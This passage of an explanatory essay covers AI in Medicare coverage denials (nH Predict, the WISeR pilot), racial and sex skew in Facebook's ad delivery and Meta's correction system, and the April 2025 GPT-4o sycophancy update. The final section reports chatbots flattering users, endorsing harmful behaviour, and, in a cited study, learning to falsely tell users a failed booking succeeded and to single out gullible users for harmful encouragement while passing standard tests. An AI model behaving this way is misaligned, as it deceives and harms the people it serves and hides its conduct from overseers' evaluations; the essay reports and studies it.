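In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how it developed nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' judgement, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid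 and disciplined care coordinators. But it can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs may learn a lot about how managers used the estimates but little about their accuracy. Elkins later gave the company until 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

The plaintiffs also need a way to calculate damages for a large group. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging in court a price filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed it to add this defence in September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

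No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins asked both sides to propose further extensions.

### What a 90 per cent reversal rate means

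The complaint's best-known allegation is that over 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. People often repeat this as a "90 per cent error rate" for nH Predict. But according to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

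The reversal rate matches the overall error rate only if patients are equally likely to appeal correct and incorrect denials. In this invented example, where appeals always reach the right answer, two insurers have the same reversal rate but very different error rates.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| All denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 900 | 900 |
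| Correct denials appealed | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 90% | 18% |

At insurer A, a tenth of denied patients appeal, whether or not the denial was correct. At insurer B, half of the wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with about 1 per cent of those correctly denied. Insurer B is probably closer to reality, since people who still can't walk have more reason to appeal than people who are nearly ready to go home. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, especially if they have no family to help. A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, because a reviewer may see new records or the patient may have got worse.

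In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least roughly 10 per cent of all denials (0.12 × 0.8) were wrong, or over 300,000. These denials covered many kinds of care, and most had nothing to do with nH Predict.

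### Why wrongful denials can pay

Suppose a nursing home costs an insurer $500 a day, and the insurer wrongly ends 1,000 stays ten days early. It saves $5 million. If 12 per cent of the patients appeal and 80 per cent of those win, the insurer has to pay for the ten days it cut from 96 stays, which costs $480,000. Handling the 120 appeals at $1,000 each costs another $120,000. The insurer still keeps $4.4 million.

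To remove that gain, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $46,000 for every reversed denial, roughly nine times the disputed bill. If only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and 90 per cent of them won, each fine would have to be about $2.8 million. Making the insurer pay only the original bill when it loses is therefore a weak deterrent.

An insurer's real gain would be smaller, because it also pays the hospital bill if a patient goes home too early and falls. Members may also leave a plan that treats them badly. But a healthy 67-year-old choosing a plan is unlikely to know how it handles nursing-home stays, and by the time members find out, they may be too ill to compare other plans.

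### Rules that require individual decisions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for private plans in 2023. The federal regulation that Tunheim cites requires an insurer to consider a patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when it decides whether care is medically necessary. An insurer would break this rule if it ended payment only because similar patients had gone home by that point in their care.

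But the rule still allows insurers to use predictions, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a prediction informed a decision or determined it. Patients also have few ways to enforce the rule. Because federal rules already cover these decisions, Tunheim dismissed the state-law claims that would have let the plaintiffs challenge them directly. That leaves most enforcement to CMS and the appeals process.

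California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further by requiring that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, rather than an AI tool, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires such tools to consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. But the reasoning in the Lokken ruling implies that state rules like these probably cannot govern Medicare Advantage plans.

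Requiring a physician's decision may not change much. UnitedHealth says physicians already make all its denials, and the law would not by itself prevent staff targets like naviHealth's. Physicians can also approve denials without much thought. According to Potter, patients in a separate lawsuit allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

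According to Elkins, an October 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not show how much of the increase the software caused, because naviHealth's staff and policies arrived at the same time. The report could not force the company to change its practices, but it helped persuade Elkins to order the release of documents going back to 2017.

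### Medicare's own experiment with AI reviews

Traditional Medicare has rarely required patients to get approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began requiring it for more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private technology companies review the requests with tools such as AI. The services include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds.

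CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or waste, or of little benefit to patients. Some control on spending is reasonable because fee-for-service payment can encourage doctors to order unnecessary treatment, as the otherwise critical *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) acknowledges. But the way CMS pays the reviewers can encourage them to deny necessary treatment.

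Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the companies receive a percentage of the savings, calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they don't have this financial incentive to deny requests.

CMS included several safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, companies with poor quality scores receive less money, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The loss of payment is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because it leaves the company no worse off than if it had approved the treatment, apart from any handling costs. For example, if a company's share of a refused $1,000 treatment is $100, it earns $100 if the denial stands and nothing if it approves the request or loses an appeal.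 Only the quality adjustments and other penalties can make wrongful denials less profitable, on average, than approvals.

The early months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the programme and released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials in those records, and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The denial count is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests there were and how many deserved approval, but the wait is clearly far too long.

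Letters released in October show that CMS had challenged four of the six companies by March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three days for an initial decision. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington. Hanson notes that the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

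Most of these failures look like the result of a rushed launch and are weak evidence about the quality of the AI. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. But *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients were still calling the pilot "horrendous" in June. Sixteen Washington hospitals surveyed in April said approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

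The pilot seems to have reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which compared the six states with others during the first six months. Steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15 per cent relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the decline.

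It is harder to say whether patients were better off without the missing treatments. Some were probably useless or harmful, while others may have helped. Some may only have been delayed. If every procedure took place four weeks later, four weeks' worth would drop out of the 26-week study period, a fall of about 15 per cent even if insurers denied nothing. Data from later months should help separate delays from refusals, but judging the refusals will require evidence about patients' health.

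In June a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on funding the WISeR pilot, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. The current stopgap spending law keeps the pilot running but expires on 11 December 2026. CMS plans to continue WISeR until the end of 2031 and may add more companies, regions and services.

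## How Facebook's advertising system sorted people by race and sex

Researchers found that Facebook showed some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. People who never see an advert for a job or a flat don't know they missed it, so they have nothing to appeal against.

Who sees an advert depends on two steps. In targeting, the advertiser picks the people it wants to reach, such as all adults within 25 miles of Cleveland. In delivery, the platform's software selects which of those people see the advert. Few advertisers can afford to reach everyone they target, so delivery greatly affects who sees the advert.

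The first scandal came in 2016, when ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from their target audience. Facebook removed most of these options after a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups. American advertisers now have to declare adverts for housing, jobs or credit. Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains in *Special Ad Categories* that they cannot aim such adverts at one sex, a narrow age range or particular postcodes. These rules limited targeting but did not change delivery, the process by which Facebook chooses who in the target audience sees an advert.

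### How the auction works

Whenever Facebook has room to show someone an advert, its software runs an instant auction among the adverts that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. Most advertisers set a budget and let Meta's software choose the bid for each viewer. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the viewer is to click. The quality score reflects users' past feedback and whether the content is appropriate, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). The advert with the highest total value wins the auction.

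Suppose a warehouse wants to hire forklift drivers and targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each of whom will see one advert. It bids $2 per click, and the advert's quality score adds 1 cent to its value. If the model predicts that 3 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women would click, the advert is worth 7 cents when shown to a man ($2 × 0.03 + $0.01) and 5 cents when shown to a woman.

The warehouse wins an auction only when its advert is worth more than the best rival advert. If the best rival advert for men is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 cents, the warehouse wins 70 per cent of those auctions. Shops compete harder for women, so if the range for them is 0 to 20 cents, the warehouse wins only 25 per cent. The table shows the two effects separately.

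| | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictions and same rivals | 700 | 700 | 50% |
| Lower predicted click rate for women | 700 | 500 | 58% |
| Stronger rivals for women | 700 | 350 | 67% |
| Both | 700 | 250 | 74% |

The warehouse targeted its job ad at everyone, but the audience was three-quarters male. This could happen even if neither the warehouse nor Meta preferred men. The predicted click is only a proxy for interest in the job and a poor measure of ability to do it. A woman who already drives a forklift may get a low score because of how other women behaved.

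### Experiments on price and prediction

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found the price effect in a 2019 study. They ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both sexes, but Facebook showed it to over 20 per cent more men than women. Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest doesn't seem to be the reason. They concluded that other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young women, so a system designed to get the most from an advertiser's budget shows the advert to more men.

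The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Facebook may have shown the advert only to the women it expected to be most interested. But separate data on advertising prices showed that women were more expensive to reach.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different jobs and homes with identical targeting. The large differences between the adverts' audiences probably come from the adverts' content and Facebook's predictions about who will respond to it. Price cannot explain most of the differences, because if women are expensive to reach, they are expensive to reach for every advert.

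In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 per cent female, and adverts for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75 per cent Black. The racial make-up of the audience also differed between housing adverts.

Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported.

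The researchers also tested whether viewers' reactions were causing the skew. They made the pictures in some adverts almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery stayed skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software analysed the pictures and used them to predict who would be interested.

Ali and colleagues also found that adverts with larger budgets reached a higher share of women, as one would expect if small budgets mostly reach men because they are cheaper to advertise to.

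An uneven audience for lumber jobs might be justified if more men are qualified for them. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed this objection in 2021 by comparing jobs that need the same qualifications but have different workforces. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart both require a driving licence, but most Domino's drivers were men and most Instacart drivers were women. They made similar comparisons for software engineers and sales staff.

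Facebook's delivery of job adverts followed the make-up of the existing workforces, so differences in qualifications could not explain the skew. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew. LinkedIn may still have had some, but the result suggests that a platform can sell job adverts without sorting people as strongly as Facebook did.

### The settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and announced a settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the suit as the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under that law. The complaint covered both the targeting and the delivery of ads, and included a disparate impact claim.

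Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum (Reuters, 2022). Meta earned that much about every 30 seconds in 2022, so the penalty alone gave it no reason to change. The settlement mattered because it also required Meta to rebuild its delivery system for housing adverts.

Meta also had to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing adverts. The tool looked for people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Meta had designed it after the 2019 settlement to ignore sex and age. An outside audit found that the tool's audiences were still skewed, presumably because interests and other data acted as proxies.

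### How Meta balances an audience

Meta's replacement, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it. Meta described the method in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding it for good results.

The system first works out each group's eligible ratio. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, counts every advert they saw in the past 30 days, and calculates each group's share of those views. This benchmark can differ from the group's share of people. If women are half of the targeted users but see more adverts because they spend more time on Facebook, their eligible ratio may be 60 per cent.

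Next comes the delivery ratio, each group's share of the views of this particular advert. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

The forklift advert's audience was 74 per cent male. If the eligible ratio was 50 per cent for each sex, the variance was ½ × (0.24 + 0.24), or 24 per cent, meaning that 24 per cent of the views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratio. The calculation for race uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

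Most users tell Facebook their sex, but Meta doesn't record their race. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postcode. The chance that someone with that name and postcode is Black is then

(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67 per cent.

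Meta uses a threshold of 50 per cent, so this person would count as Black. It adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy, and does not keep the estimates in its user database. But the method misclassifies some people, such as Black people with common surnames in mostly white areas, so an advert's audience can look balanced by estimated race when it is not.

If an advert's audience is unbalanced, the VRS raises or lowers its bids for particular viewers. The software that does this receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. It learns which adjustments tend to bring the audience closer to the benchmark.

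### Did it work?

The settlement required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, which it pays, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. The table shows the percentage of housing adverts that had to stay within each variance limit and the percentage that did.

| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
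|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta met every target, but about one in seven of the more widely seen adverts was still more than 10 per cent away from the benchmark for race.

Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied and got identical results. This shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct, but it is weaker evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested the calculations on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50 per cent threshold for estimating race. It did not buy test adverts, which would have provided a check independent of Meta's data.

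Imana and colleagues bought adverts and ran each one twice, once normally and once labelled as a housing advert, which switches on the VRS. Advertisers must label real housing adverts, so the researchers used adverts for other things, such as a hair product, golf and college courses. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and spent $20 on each advert.

With the VRS, the variance by race fell from above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs to below 10 per cent in all of them, and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already within 5 per cent for 15 of the 18 adverts. The researchers had to estimate the benchmark from the average results of the VRS adverts, which probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. But the improvement on race is too consistent for that choice to explain it.

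### Balance at a lower level

A system can balance an audience by showing an advert to more people in one group or to fewer in another. In the forklift example, Meta could raise the bid for women to $4.50, and the advert would reach 700 men and 500 women. Or it could cut the bid for men to 80 cents, and the advert would reach 340 men and 250 women. Both results are within the 10 per cent limit, but the second reaches no more women than before and 360 fewer men.

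Something like this seems to happen in practice. In experiments by Imana and colleagues, the VRS reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 per cent. In four of the six tests for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert.

This cost may be avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. However, it would require the advertiser to know people's race or Meta to estimate it. Setting budgets by race could also be challenged legally for treating people differently because of race.

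The settlement's targets have other gaps. They count views, not people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score. They also count adverts equally, however many people see them. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it does this, but the published results do not rule it out.

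The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit adverts. Meta (2023) said the goal was for the audiences of these adverts to reflect more closely the people advertisers had targeted. It set no public targets for the extension, which appears to have been much weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without any correction. The size of the gap is uncertain because the result comes from three repetitions with one advert, but it suggests that Meta did more where a court could enforce a numerical target.

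In January 2025 Meta widened the credit category to cover other financial products, such as insurance. College adverts remained outside the special categories, although an earlier audit had found racial bias in their delivery.

### After the settlement expired

Court oversight ended on 27 June 2026, the date set in the agreement that the Justice Department announced in 2023. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have said publicly whether the VRS is still running. Meta's rules for advertisers are still in place, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded an update to Meta's help page on special categories in September 2026. But the rules concern targeting, so Meta could keep them while switching off the VRS, which corrects delivery.

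Public reporting seems to have stopped well before the deadline. The latest review listed on the Justice Department's page about the case is from October 2024, with an update that December. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was last updated in January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews without the department publishing them.

The department is unlikely to demand a new agreement, because the VRS adjusts bids until racial shares match a benchmark, which fits poorly with the department's June 2026 opinion against disparate-impact rules. Meta therefore faces little federal legal pressure to keep the VRS, and dropping it would probably make housing adverts cheaper to deliver.

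### Challenges in Europe and California

European regulators have moved the other way. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) reports that the adverts for mechanics and electricians went mainly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

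In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex and had failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the complainants' tests had found that some adverts went more often to certain age groups. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Late that year the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, also found unlawful discrimination and gave Meta three months to fix it.

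Neither body can enforce its findings as a court can, and Meta does not appear to have announced a European version of the VRS. The VRS relies on American data to estimate race, but the European findings concern sex, which most users state themselves. In Europe, Meta could therefore probably apply the part of the system that deals with sex without much new technology.

Private lawsuits remain possible in the United States. In 2023 a California appeals court revived a case brought by Samantha Liapes, who said Facebook had withheld insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. Facebook invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The court held that the law did not block her claim, because she was challenging Facebook's own tools. It did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated against her.

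### The case for relevance

Meta's main defence is that relevant adverts serve everyone, because users see adverts that interest them and advertisers don't pay to reach people who will ignore them. Berty Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group that helped bring the complaints. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that platforms justify using personal data by saying that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click, but that a profile does not show whether someone is suited to a job.

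For most products, Meta's defence is convincing. Someone who never sees an advert for golf clubs loses very little, and a small business with $20 to spend benefits from reaching likely customers. The Variance Reduction System also raises advertising costs, including for employers and landlords who already wanted a mixed audience.

The defence is much weaker for jobs and housing, where the people who lose out are not the ones whose clicks trained the model. An employer that fills its vacancy cheaply has no reason to ask who never saw the advert, and Meta has no reason to volunteer that information. The comparison of Domino's and Instacart also showed that Facebook judged relevance partly by who already worked for a company, which should not affect who hears about an opening.

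Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit adverts only. That would help people who are already looking for work and suspect they are missing some adverts. It would do less for people who don't know that Facebook sorts job adverts at all, so whether ranking is on or off by default would matter more than whether users can change it.

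## Training ChatGPT on user approval: the April 2025 update

Facebook's advertising system favoured adverts that people seemed likely to click. Chatbot developers can make a similar mistake by training a model to give replies that users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, then withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

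### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies ran into this problem before chatbot developers did. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or stay on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

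The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically vary), and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 higher overall than the recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, which gives a company more chances to show adverts.

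Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from users' political opponents. The study covered only the top of each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, it shows that what people say they want can differ from how they behave, and can favour views they already agree with.

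### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It then learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a score, known as the reward signal, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

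People can't rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, a preference model, to predict their ratings. Human raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The preference model then learns to give each reply a score, r, so that

chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56 times out of 100, the agreeable reply scores about 0.24 higher. This difference is small but favours agreement every time, so training that pushes a chatbot hard towards higher scores could make it agree almost always.

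Raters may prefer agreement because people enjoy having their views confirmed. Raters also often lack the time or knowledge to check a reply, and a confident false answer can look better than a dull correction.

### Warnings before the update

Researchers had described the problem well before April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked factual questions, then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

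To see whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It rated a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Part of that is probably a bias towards fuller answers, since the model usually rated the correction higher when it came with an explanation. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it still rated the false reply above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

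Users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own questions, often about their own lives, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to somebody else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training on such clicks, which developers can collect for free. They used small models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, and simulated the users with other language models.

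In one experiment, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another experiment, users discussed personal problems, and only 2 per cent were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

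Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change in that second chatbot. An average over all users would also barely change, because 98 out of 100 got good advice. Fixing the training data was difficult too. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

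These experiments show that a small minority of users can be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't measure how often real people reward harmful replies.

### Four days in April

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The company published two explanations of the updated model's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), was more detailed and more tentative about the cause.

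According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

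Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and their ratings and usage are compared with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the update. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

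OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon shared examples of excessive praise, and some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT celebrated hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

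By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How a small change can tip the balance

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.80 on quality and 0.60 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.70 and 0.90. If the developer adds approval to the reward with weight w, the totals are

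honest reply: 0.80 + 0.60w

flattering reply: 0.70 + 0.90w.

The flattering reply wins once 0.30w is greater than 0.10, which happens when w exceeds one third.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

This may explain how changes that looked harmless separately did damage together. If two changes each put a weight of 0.2 on approval, neither alone is enough to make training favour the flattering reply, but their combined weight of 0.4 is.

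The example also suggests why the A/B tests were so encouraging. They measured users' approval, which had risen from 0.60 to 0.90, but not the fall in quality. A test that uses much the same measure as the training will tend to show that the training worked.

### Are human ratings to blame?

Research from late 2026 suggests that human ratings explain less of chatbots' everyday sycophancy than many people assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) analysed three collections of these ratings. They counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies, and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

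The results also depended on who did the rating. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, favored agreement by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions more carefully.

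*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined when sycophancy appears during training. It tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92 per cent as high as those they had after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

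This moves some of the responsibility from users to developers, who choose the example answers. But the thumbs-up signal may still have contributed to the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Yang and colleagues studied small models trained from published data, while OpenAI added feedback from its own users to a model already in use. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before it, so something in the update must have caused the increase. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up signal from the update, which would show how much the signal contributed.

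### How flattery affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 chatbots with human advisers and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The chatbots still endorsed the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

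The Decoder describes a typical case. Someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park for not providing bins.

A chatbot may give a sycophantic reply even when it can recognise bad behaviour. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models to judge people's conduct independently and then to reply to those people. Models that had judged the conduct wrong often left that judgement out of the reply, so giving them more knowledge would not fix this kind of sycophancy.

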